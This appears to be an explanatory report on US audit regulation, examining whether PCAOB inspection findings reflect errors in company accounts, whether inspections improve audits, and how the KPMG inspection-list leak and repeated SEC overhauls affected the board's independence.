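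This is correct, but it could take years for Auditor A's record to show that it doesn't check the accounts. If one company in 50 produced misstated accounts, Auditor A could approve them all without opening a file and be right 49 times out of 50. Its record would look worse than a careful auditor's only after someone else found the error in the fiftieth.

The same problem arises across a whole market. Suppose there are 1,000 audits, of which 300 are deficient, and that 5% of companies give their auditor draft accounts with a material misstatement. Auditors who do enough work catch four in five of these errors, and the companies correct them before publication. Auditors who do too little catch one in five. The published accounts would then look like this:

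| | Accounts right | Accounts materially wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit had enough evidence | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Audit was deficient | 288 | 12 | 300 |

The deficiency rate is 30%, and 19 companies have published wrong accounts. If someone later finds a third of those errors, about six companies, or 0.6%, will restate their accounts. The audit firms could truthfully say that the accounts were accurate in 96% of the deficient audits.

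Investors depended most on the audit at the 50 companies whose draft accounts were wrong. The careful auditors caught 28 of the 35 errors they faced, and the others caught three of 15. Investors in a company with a deficient audit had a 4% chance of relying on wrong accounts, compared with 1% for investors in the other companies.

The restatement rate would give little warning if auditing got much worse. If all 1,000 audits were deficient, auditors would miss four errors in five, 40 companies would publish wrong accounts, and about 13 would restate. That restatement rate, 1.3%, would still be well below the 5% rule of thumb. These figures assume that managers would not misstate more often once they learned how little their auditors checked.

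### How many errors stay hidden

Nobody knows what share of errors comes to light. Doxey and colleagues review several attempts to estimate how many stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, who came under new scrutiny after the firm collapsed. From what emerged, they estimated that 41% of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that 10% had been committing securities fraud. Those years may not resemble the present. Zakolyukina modelled chief executives' incentives to inflate the share price and estimated that between 2% and 22% of them misstate earnings each year. She estimated the total effect at less than 1% of market value.

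Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. When asked directly, nobody admitted to fraud in the financial statements. The survey also included a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group's list has an extra, incriminating statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts indicates what share of people it applies to. The experiment estimated that 12.4% had seen fraud at their company within five years, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 23.6%.

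Doxey and colleagues object that these estimates rest on strong assumptions, and doubt that people with good reasons to find errors could miss so many. The estimates vary too much to establish a rate, but they are a reason not to treat restatements as a nearly complete count of errors.

### Whether findings match other signs of a bad audit

Researchers can also test whether deficient audits look bad on measures that the PCAOB does not control. Aobdia (2019), in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?*, compared 15 such measures with the confidential results of PCAOB inspections and of audit firms' internal inspections. Three measures were associated with both sets of results: whether the company restated its accounts, whether it reported zero or a small profit, and how much it paid for the audit. Seven were associated with only one set, and five with neither.

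*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia's earlier draft of the same research, gives the size of the effects for PCAOB inspections, using data on 3,997 audits inspected from 2003 to 2012. Of these, 27% had a finding of the kind now in Part I.A. A restatement raised the probability of a finding by 11 percentage points, and earnings that just reached zero raised it by seven. Together, the public measures explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in findings.

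To illustrate the 11-point difference, suppose 50 of 1,000 inspected companies restate. About 19 of the 50 would have had a deficient audit, along with 251 of the other 950. The chance of a restatement would be about 7% after a deficient audit and 4% after a clean one. The difference matters, but an investor could not use inspection results to identify the companies with misstated accounts.

The true link could be weaker or stronger than the measured one. An inspection finding sometimes prompts the search that leads to a restatement, which would create an association even if deficient audits had no more errors than others. In the example, chance alone would put 13 or 14 of the restating companies among the deficient audits, so five or six restatements prompted by inspectors would account for the whole difference. The association with barely positive earnings does not have this problem, because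 companies report their earnings before the inspectors arrive. But inspectors read only part of each file, and many errors may never be discovered, both of which would make the measured link weaker than the true one.

Because PCAOB inspections and the firms' own inspections agree, the findings are less likely to reflect only the regulator's preferences. However, the audits that firms inspect may not be typical of their work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams can often predict which of their audits the firm will inspect, and that they put more effort into those. They also found some evidence that financial reporting improved in the same year at the companies whose audits were inspected, which suggests that the extra effort went into more than paperwork.

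*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2020) instead tested the usual measures of audit quality against allegations about auditors in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits, over violations from 1978 to 2016. According to Doxey and colleagues, restatements were the best predictor of SEC enforcement, which is a good reason to treat a restatement as a sign of a bad audit. But the SEC and shareholders can pursue only the errors they know about, so the study cannot show that a company without a restatement had a good audit.

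### What random samples would add

The PCAOB mostly inspects audits that it expects to be difficult. Doxey and colleagues argue that this helps the firms' case, because even the riskiest audits have led to few restatements. The argument holds only if inspections are good at uncovering errors, which is doubtful because inspectors lack access to the company.

Aobdia tried to correct for the selection with a statistical model of how the PCAOB chooses audits, and the associations held. Such a model needs factors that affect whether inspectors choose an audit but not what they find in it, and Aobdia identified two from discussions inside the PCAOB. A random sample would make this correction unnecessary.

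The PCAOB already selects some audits at random. Its reports on BDO, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC give the number of deficient audits that inspectors had chosen because of their risk. The rest were selected at random or by the target team.

| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based selections | Deficient among all other selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 of 128 (40%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| 2024 | 46 of 138 (33%) | 8 of 47 (17%) |
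| 2025 | 30 of 138 (22%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |

The rate fell in both columns, so the decline at these firms cannot be due only to easier risk-based selections. The lower rate in the last column suggests that the headline figures overstate the problem in ordinary audits.

The samples are too small to estimate by how much. None of the 12 KPMG audits that inspectors chose at random in 2025 was deficient. But if one in five of all KPMG's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would still have included no deficient audits about 7% of the time. To estimate a true rate of 10% to within three percentage points, the PCAOB would need roughly 400 random selections, about half of the audits it inspects in a year. It could spread them over three years, though it would have to inspect fewer risky audits.

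It could also choose audits at random within groups of similar risk. Suppose a firm has 500 high-risk audits and 1,500 ordinary ones. Inspectors draw 150 high-risk audits and find 45 deficient (30%), and draw 50 ordinary ones and find 3 deficient (6%). The raw rate is 48 out of 200, or 24%. Applying each group's rate to its full size gives 150 deficient high-risk audits and 90 deficient ordinary ones, a total of 240, or 12% of the firm's 2,000 audits. The inspectors would still spend most of their time on risky audits, and the public would get an estimate for the whole firm.

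Even if inspectors chose audits at random, they would not learn how many accounts are wrong, because they would still be reading the auditor's file instead of the company's books.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test would be for an independent team with access to the books to re-test the same accounts at companies with deficient audits and at similar companies with clean ones, without knowing which were which. If the team found errors about equally often in both groups, the firms would be right that deficiencies reveal little about the accounts. If it found errors several times as often after deficient audits, Williams would be right to treat deficiencies as a risk to investors. The test would be expensive, because the team would need about 420 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the two-by-two example, 4%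 against 1%.

The PCAOB could partly answer this question with less work by publishing what happens after a finding. For each deficient audit, it could report whether the firm went back to the company's records, what the firm tested, and the size of any error found. If many thorough searches found no errors, that would be much better evidence for the firms' position than the current lack of restatements.

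Researchers could also follow inspected companies for ten years and compare restatements after deficient and clean audits, excluding restatements that the inspection itself prompted. Outsiders cannot do this, because the PCAOB's downloadable data come from reports that do not name the clients. But the board gave Aobdia the confidential data for 2003 to 2012, and it could do the same for later years.

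Restatements never include the errors that auditors catch before publication, and catching those errors is the main benefit of an audit. Audit firms know about these errors because they ask management to correct them. If careful teams got far more errors corrected than deficient teams did at companies of similar size and risk, the difference would directly measure the protection lost.

The re-audits of BF Borgers' former clients allow a rough version of the first test. Researchers could compare the restatement rate among these companies with the rate among similar companies that changed auditors for ordinary reasons. The result would probably overstate the danger of a typical deficiency, because BF Borgers was an extreme case.

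## Whether inspecting auditors improves their audits

Inspection seems to improve audits, mainly because firms correct the faults that inspectors find. The evidence comes from studies comparing auditors who faced inspection or heavy criticism with auditors who did not. Changes in the deficiency rate are not conclusive evidence, because the rate depends partly on how closely inspectors look.

### Why a falling rate proves little

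PCAOB inspectors found deficient work on internal controls (ICFR) in 4% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2010 and in 33% by 2013. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, attribute the rise to the inspectors, whom the PCAOB had told in 2010 to concentrate on the auditing of internal controls.

Over the same years, auditors seem to have become better at finding material weaknesses in companies' internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). An auditor who finds one must issue an adverse opinion on ICFR, which warns investors. Companies that later restated their accounts should usually have received an adverse opinion, and the share with one rose to more than double its earlier level.

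| Big Four firms | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients with an adverse ICFR opinion | 10.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| The same, among clients that later restated | 19.9% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Average number of audits per firm with an ICFR deficiency | 4.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

Between 2005 and 2010, auditors gave fewer and fewer warnings, even to companies whose accounts were wrong. Yet inspectors reported few deficiencies in this work in those years, and none at the Big Four in 2008. Judged by these findings, the auditors would have seemed to be doing well while they were missing more weaknesses.

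A deficiency rate can also fall by luck, since a firm with an unusually bad year will probably do better in the next one. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group. Suppose auditors who face inspection warn 2% of their clients before inspections begin and 5% afterwards, while similar auditors who face none go from 2% to 4%. Two points of the first group's three-point increase would probably have happened anyway, so only one point can be attributed to inspection. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without inspection.

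### Foreign auditors beyond the PCAOB's reach

The United States has no such comparison group, because every firm that audits issuers is subject to inspection. The PCAOB must also inspect the foreign auditors of companies registered with the SEC, but some governments have prohibited these inspections. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used the prohibitions to compare foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

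The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, and reported more material weaknesses in controls. Their clients also did less earnings management, such as adjusting estimates to reach a profit target. Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups of auditors before PCAOB inspections began. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

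The result on earnings management suggests that the audits themselves were stricter. More warnings alone could mean only that auditors had become more cautious in wording their opinions, but that would not change a client's reported profits. The main weakness is that governments decided which auditors the PCAOB could inspect. A country that keeps foreign inspectors out may also differ in its courts, its press or the companies it sends to US markets, and any of these could have changed after inspections began.

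Lamoreaux's comparison also combines the effect of an inspection with the effect of knowing that one may come. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, tried to separate the two effects. They studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used a foreign auditor registered with the PCAOB. An auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies beyond the effect of the threat of inspection.

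PCAOB inspectors would not open the files of companies without a US listing, so audit firms had no reason to tidy those files for inspection. If these audits improved, the firms had probably changed something that applied to all their work, such as their methods or training. Another explanation is that the firms' international networks tightened their procedures at about the same time.

### How investors and companies responded

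DeFond and Lennox report that Gipper, Leuz and Maffett made use of the different times at which inspections started. Most US audit firms had their first inspection before most foreign firms did, so for a while the researchers could compare the clients of inspected auditors with the clients of auditors still waiting. They measured how strongly share prices responded to unexpected earnings. For example, if a company's share price used to rise by $1.00 when it earned 10 cents a share more than investors expected, and now rises by $1.20, investors are putting more trust in the reported figure.

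Share prices responded more strongly after the auditor's inspection. This is evidence that investors found the accounts more credible, but not that the accounts were more accurate. Investors might have been reassured simply because somebody was checking the auditors.

The same problem affects research on what companies do with that credibility. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) studied companies outside the United States whose auditors had received an inspection report with no deficiencies. These companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased their investment by 0.5% of assets. Shroff's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) explains that more credible accounts make it easier for companies to get outside finance, and so to pay for new projects.

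The effects were larger for companies that had trouble raising money and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Loan contracts also began to include more financial covenants. These are conditions tied to a borrower's reported figures, so they are of little use to lenders who don't trust those figures.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the research, which MIT Sloan describes, used data from 35 countries for 2002 to 2014 and estimated the increases at 0.5% of assets for capital and 0.3% for investment. The published estimate for capital is nearly three times as large.

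Clients also seemed to value inspection when they chose an auditor. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2020) reports that non-US auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after PCAOB inspections, relative to other auditors in the same country.

### What US firms did after criticism

Because DeFond and Lennox could not find uninspected US auditors, they compared firms that received more criticism with firms that received less. They used 13,933 opinions on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) for the financial years 2010 to 2013, from eight firms that the PCAOB inspected every year and 94 that it inspected every three years. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them.

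After inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the firm issued more adverse ICFR opinions. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 2.0% at a firm with ICFR deficiencies in about 3% of its inspected audits, near the bottom of the range, and 5.2% at a firm with ICFR deficiencies in 39%, near the top. Deficiencies in other parts of the audit had no such effect, so the firms seem to have responded to the particular criticism they received.

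Criticised firms do not seem to have issued more warnings just to look strict. If they had, many of those warnings would have gone to companies with sound controls, and the link between warnings and later restatements would have weakened, but it did not. Firms also had little to gain from such a tactic, because the PCAOB chose which audits to inspect without regard to the auditor's opinion, and firms that had issued more warnings did not get better results at their next inspection. The inspection reports criticised how firms had tested controls or judged the weaknesses they found, and none criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion.

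The comparison leaves out any improvement that all the firms shared. Even a firm with few deficiencies may have worked harder because it expected an inspection, but DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected firm to compare it with. They also studied only one part of the audit, so their results do not show whether firms became better at testing revenue or loan losses.

### After a finding, and after a clean result

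Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* uses confidential PCAOB data for 2003 to 2013 that include the names of the inspected companies. For the eight largest firms, Aobdia also had the hours that each audit team worked from 2008 to 2013. He could therefore follow individual audits after the inspectors left.

When inspectors published a finding about an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year, compared with audits that had not been inspected, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018). Partners increased their hours by 20%. On an audit that normally takes 5,000 hours, including 200 from partners, this would mean about 450 more hours, including 40 from partners. Two years after the finding, these clients restated their accounts less often.

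Firms also put more work into other audits by the same partner or office. Inspectors looked at only about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits each of the largest firms did in a year, so inspection could do little for most investors unless it also affected the other 950.

By contrast, when an audit passed inspection, the quality of the company's financial reporting declined the next year, and the auditor's hours fell the year after that. Aobdia suggests that teams relax because the PCAOB is less likely to choose the same audit again soon. A team that passes may also conclude that it has been doing more than the PCAOB requires. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry were an exception, perhaps because their clients pay for a higher standard.

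About 72% of the inspected audits passed, so more of them were at risk of this decline than received the extra attention that follows a finding. Aobdia still thinks the overall effect is positive, but that depends heavily on the spillover to uninspected audits, which are far more numerous. He suggests random inspections, so that a team could no longer count on avoiding inspection after a good result.

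The study's main weakness is that the PCAOB usually chooses risky audits to inspect, and the audits with findings are the worst of those. A company with messy accounts might need more audit hours the following year even without an inspection. Some of these companies would also have restated their financial statements less often later simply because their worst year was over.

### What auditors say about inspection

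Many auditors think inspections mostly catch differences of opinion. Johnson, Keune and Winchel interviewed auditors who said their clients had little interest in the details of inspection reports and saw little value in the findings. But the interviews suggested that a bad result hurts an auditor's pay and chances of promotion. The published version of DeFond and Lennox's study (2017) cites other interviews in which auditors said inspectors lacked the technical expertise and incentives to find faults whose correction would improve audits.

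Auditors can respond to inspections by writing more down without testing more. *Reforms to the Market for Audit and Assurance Services* cites research in Australia, where the threat of random inspection led firms to put too much documentation in their files. For example, a team might spend an afternoon recording why it did not test a small account instead of asking why a large one had changed.

Aobdia and Petacchi studied audit firms' own internal inspections and found that teams who put in extra effort before an inspection were more likely to get a good rating. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, an earlier draft of their study, reports that the extra effort improved the client's accounts only at firms with effective inspection programmes. At other firms, it probably went into excessive documentation.

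The American results are hard to explain by paperwork alone. A firm that wanted only more documentation could leave most of the writing to junior staff, but partners increased their hours by a larger percentage than the team as a whole. Partners may have spent some of that time reviewing notes, but restatements also fell, and better notes would not correct a company's accounts. Firms probably documented more than they needed to and also did better work.

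### Whether the published reports help clients choose

If companies moved to auditors with good inspection reports, firms would have a commercial reason to improve. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, tested this using 545 early PCAOB reports, which together listed 731 weaknesses, and found no effect on firms' market share. Larger firms and firms with poor peer reviews tended to have more weaknesses, but the researchers still found no effect when they compared each firm's number of weaknesses with the number they had predicted for it.

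Hilary and Lennox found in 2005 that, under the old peer review system, audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after an unfavourable one. Lennox and Pittman argued that clients responded differently to PCAOB inspections because the PCAOB discloses less. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall opinion and published its serious quality control problems, while the PCAOB gives no overall rating and keeps those problems confidential if the firm fixes them in time. They concluded that the public knew less about the quality of audit firms under the new system.

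They also found a serious fault in peer review. A firm that received an unfavourable opinion was more likely to choose a different reviewer the next time. Firms cannot replace the PCAOB in this way. The old peer review reports were more useful to clients even though firms had some power to avoid critical reviewers.

Lennox and Pittman studied the early reports, before the PCAOB published how many audits it had inspected at the largest firms. Readers could not calculate a deficiency rate for those firms, so later reports may be more useful. Their study also measures whether clients reacted rather than whether audits improved, and a firm can learn from criticism that its clients never read.

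The results from abroad do not contradict the U.S. results. In a country where the PCAOB inspects only some auditors, being inspected sets a firm apart from its competitors. In the United States every firm can say that the PCAOB inspects it, so a client would have to compare the inspection reports to tell firms apart.

Aobdia found that US clients of the larger audit firms were more likely to change auditors after an inspection finding about their own audit. Many clients learn of the finding because their contract requires the auditor to tell them. In some cases the auditor dropped the client, which it may do if the client refuses to provide the information a proper audit needs. Aobdia saw no such increase among clients of smaller firms, and he speculates that some of them prefer an auditor who asks few questions.

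### Costs and the firms that left

Better audits cost more. DeFond and Lennox found that audit fees rose after inspectors reported more ICFR deficiencies, but only at the firms inspected every year. Clients of smaller firms may be unwilling to pay for extra work. Johnson and colleagues asked 18 of the auditors they interviewed about the cost of fixing deficiencies, and 12 said it was hard to pass on to clients. A firm that cannot raise its fees has to accept a lower profit or put off the improvement.

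According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, firms inspected every three years have fewer chances to learn from inspectors than firms inspected annually, but annual inspection may require more staff time, including the hours needed to answer deficiencies. DeFond and Lennox do not claim that the benefits exceed the costs. To judge that, they would have needed to put a price on the errors that better audits prevent.

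DeFond and Lennox concluded in 2011 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had improved audit quality by prompting small, low-quality firms to stop auditing public companies. Similarly, Lennox and Pittman found that firms with poor results were the most likely to drop out of peer review, which continued after 2002 with a focus on private companies.

When weak audit firms leave the market, average audit quality can rise even if the remaining firms do not improve. Investors benefit if the departing firms' clients move to better auditors, but those clients have fewer auditors to choose from and may pay more. Researchers cannot attribute this effect to inspection alone, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also introduced registration, new penalties and new rules.

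### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on checking reviewers comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, involving 473 plants, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

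The researchers chose about half the plants at random and left the others under the usual system, in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor. For the chosen plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors based on their accuracy.

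Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants.

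The researchers assigned plants to the two groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of plant or manager. This makes the experiment stronger than any of the PCAOB studies as evidence that the whole package worked.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the repeat checks, because the same plants also got auditors whom they had neither chosen nor paid. The auditors may have become honest because someone might repeat their measurements, because they no longer feared losing a customer, or for both reasons. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed one group of plants that chose and paid their auditors but had repeat checks, and another with assigned auditors and no repeat checks. The effect of the accuracy payments is also hard to separate from that of the checks, because calculating the payments required repeat measurements.

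The repeat checks in Gujarat were also stronger than a PCAOB inspection. The independent staff measured the pollution themselves and could compare their result with the auditor's, whereas PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's file.

### Remediation and the alternatives

An inspector can improve audits by finding errors in the accounts, deterring careless work, publishing results that clients act on, or making firms fix their methods. The studies give the most support to the last of these.

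Inspections prompt too few corrections to clients' accounts to explain much of any improvement in audits. Lennox and Pittman cite a count of 316 early reports on small firms, of which 22 disclosed that the inspection had led a client to restate its accounts. That is 7% of the reports, and one report can cover several audits. Restatements linked to inspections have been even rarer at the largest firms.

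Deterrence probably matters too. Auditors put in less effort after a clean inspection, when a repeat visit became less likely, as one would expect if the chance of inspection had kept them careful. But Fung and colleagues found that the first inspections of foreign auditors had some effect beyond that of the threat alone, which suggests that deterrence is not the only way inspections work.

Publicity appears to have helped foreign companies raise money and helped inspected foreign auditors win clients. In the United States, there is only weak evidence that published reports lead clients to switch audit firms. The reports may still put pressure on a firm's leaders, who do not want its name beside a high deficiency rate.

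The most detailed findings are consistent with remediation, in which firms fix the problems inspectors identify. Firms changed the part of the audit that inspectors had criticised and spent more hours on related, uninspected audits. DeFond and Lennox also found a slightly stronger response when they counted from the date of the inspection report than from the end of the inspectors' work, which suggests that improvements took time or that firms waited for the report before acting.

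Aobdia found that audit quality improved most when the firm had also received a Part II criticism of its quality control system. These criticisms, which stay confidential unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, may therefore do more to improve audits than the public findings.

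## Whether the inspector stays independent of the firms and of politics

From 2015 to 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors were about to examine. Since then, the pressure on the PCAOB has come mostly from the government. The SEC has overhauled the board three times since 2017, and in 2026 it cut the board's budget. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% during these changes, and people disagree about why.

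### How KPMG got the lists

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013, up from 34% a year earlier, and the SEC's accounting staff were highly critical. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB who had worked on the team that inspected KPMG. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet took confidential files with him on a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015, the subjects inspectors would examine in each, and the criteria for choosing them.

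On Sweet's first day at KPMG, partners asked him over lunch about the PCAOB's inspections. He later testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality at the firm's national office, told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within about a week, Sweet had handed over the complete list.

The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits. Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so they could prepare better answers. He also passed the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's choices. When a colleague was pitching for the audit of a Spanish bank, Sweet sent him the PCAOB's confidential comment forms on another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank.

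The 2016 list was more valuable. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader and a friend of Sweet's, had joined him at KPMG in August 2015. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion, phoned her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. KPMG had signed its opinions on these companies but was still within the 45 days then allowed for assembling the workpapers. Staff from the national office reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. An existing monitoring programme covered 35 bank audits, and to hide the reason for the review, one partner told all 35 teams that the firm was gathering information for a routine report.

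In February 2017 Wada passed on 47 stock symbols, which Holder took to be the final list for that year. KPMG was still doing these audits, so it could have changed the work as well as the files. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". The scheme ended when a partner who had received a warning about her audit suspected where the warning came from. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB.

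Part of the problem was that inspectors were looking for jobs at the firm they inspected. *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018) alleged that Holder continued to work on KPMG inspections while applying for a job there, which broke PCAOB rules. It also alleged that Wada sent her his résumé along with the preliminary list for 2017 and asked for help getting hired.

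### What the leak did to KPMG's results

KPMG had often been criticized for how it audited banks' allowances for loan losses, but in the 2016 inspections it received no comments on the general part of this allowance. PCAOB staff singled out two of the bank audits Sweet had reviewed as good work they wanted to understand. After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits instead and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

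The ten replacement banks were not a random sample, and the inspectors may have looked harder because they knew by then what KPMG had done. Still, stricter inspection alone can't easily explain the difference between none and six out of ten. One of the partners involved had worried that if KPMG lost its source, deficiencies could return and the firm would struggle to explain them.

The leak is a clear case of inspection results improving much more than the underlying audits. Similar leaks could also explain why Hendricks and colleagues found that firms had fewer deficiencies after hiring former PCAOB inspection staff. One scandal cannot show how often this happens, and most of these hires may have helped firms legitimately.

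### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicitly using PCAOB data and for cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Auditors at every level had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Some of the exams were part of training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 after an earlier audit failure.

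The firm had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, and it began locking its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing an audit report. The PCAOB's *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions* described a review that had strengthened the regulator's own safeguards against leaks.

Sweet, Holder and two former KPMG partners pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Middendorf and Wada went to trial in 2019, and a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

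Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain someone's money or property. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled, in a separate case about a health agency, that confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In a July 2023 filing, a *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors conceded that the same reasoning applied to the inspection lists, which had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The court sent the case back for dismissal that December, as King & Spalding noted.

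In March 2024 a judge also threw out Holder's convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). She had served eight months in prison. The other three people who had pleaded guilty had their convictions overturned too.

KPMG admitted the leak, so these outcomes do not cast doubt on the facts. But they weaken the deterrent, because prosecutors facing another leak of this kind could not rely on the wire fraud law. The charge of conspiring to defraud the SEC did not depend on whether the leaked information was property, but the jury acquitted on that charge.

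### Three overhauls of the board

| Date | SEC chair | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Jay Clayton | Replaced all five members and made William Duhnke chair |
| June 2021 | Gary Gensler | Removed Duhnke and invited applications for all five seats |
| January 2026 | Paul Atkins | Appointed four of the five members, with Demetrios Logothetis as chair |

The first overhaul came after the KPMG leak, and *PCAOB gets new chairman, complete new board membership* (Journal of Accountancy, 2017) described it as a complete change. The PCAOB may well have needed new leaders after its staff gave its secrets to a firm, but the overhaul also broke with custom. Until then, according to *SEC Removes PCAOB Chairman Duhnke, Seeks to Fill All Board Member Positions* (Ho, 2021), members could expect to serve two terms, or at least to finish the one they had.

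Politics was more visible in 2021, when the SEC removed Duhnke as PCAOB chair. Progressive groups had complained that he was too friendly to the audit firms and that the board had four Republican appointees and no Democrats. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had pressed the SEC to replace the board a month earlier, according to Reuters' *US SEC ousts head of accounting watchdog*. The SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Elad Roisman, voted against the removal. They warned that replacing the board with every change of administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms and destabilize the PCAOB.

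The board's makeup changed again after the next administration took office. George Botic, a board member who had once run the inspections programme, became acting chair in mid-2025. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named Logothetis and three other new members and kept Botic on the board. Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors". Logothetis had retired in 2019 after 40 years at EY, where he was lead partner for several of its largest clients.

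The SEC can dismiss board members at any time, so the new members' staggered terms give them little protection. Audit firms can also influence the inspector indirectly through the SEC's power over the board, as investor groups did in 2021.

### Abolition, budget cuts and enforcement

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB. The Senate removed that provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, and the board survived.

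The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC 2026). It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Atkins argued that the fee that funds the board works like a tax on public companies, and that the SEC's control of the budget is a check on the board's considerable power over audit firms. He has a point, because the companies that pay the fee have no vote on it. But a regulator that controls an inspector's budget can also discourage strict inspections without overruling any findings.

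George Kramer, the former PCAOB lawyer, adds in the same post that the SEC required a substantial reduction in staff, though smaller than at some other agencies. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the board was considering deep cuts. Staff had done most of the work on the 2025 inspections before the 2026 budget took effect, so any damage it did to inspections would appear in later results.

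The budget also reduced the PCAOB's enforcement unit, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. The SEC, which can also bring cases against auditors, is setting up its own group for this work even though its staff has shrunk by 18%. Ryan Wolfe, the chief accountant in the SEC's enforcement division, said the group would pursue fundamental failures, such as an audit that never had the required second review, and he did not expect it to second-guess auditors' judgments. Many Part I.A deficiencies involve judgments about how much testing was enough, so the new group may not pursue the less blatant cases.

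*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Audit firms have lawyers, a trade association and a direct commercial interest in how the board inspects them. Most investors have too little at stake in any one inspection rule to argue about it, so closing the office would probably weaken investors' influence more than the firms'.

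### Inspecting quality control instead of files

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate less on individual audit files and more on each firm's quality control system. According to Accounting Today, he argues that an inspection at this level examines the firm's governance, culture, monitoring and correction of mistakes, and whether they consistently produce good audits. He calls the redesign his top priority. In July 2026 the PCAOB named 12 people to advise on it, according to *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council* (Bramwell, 2026).

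There is a good case for the change. Inspectors see only a small share of a large firm's audits, and Aobdia's results suggest that criticizing a firm's quality control helps improve its audits.

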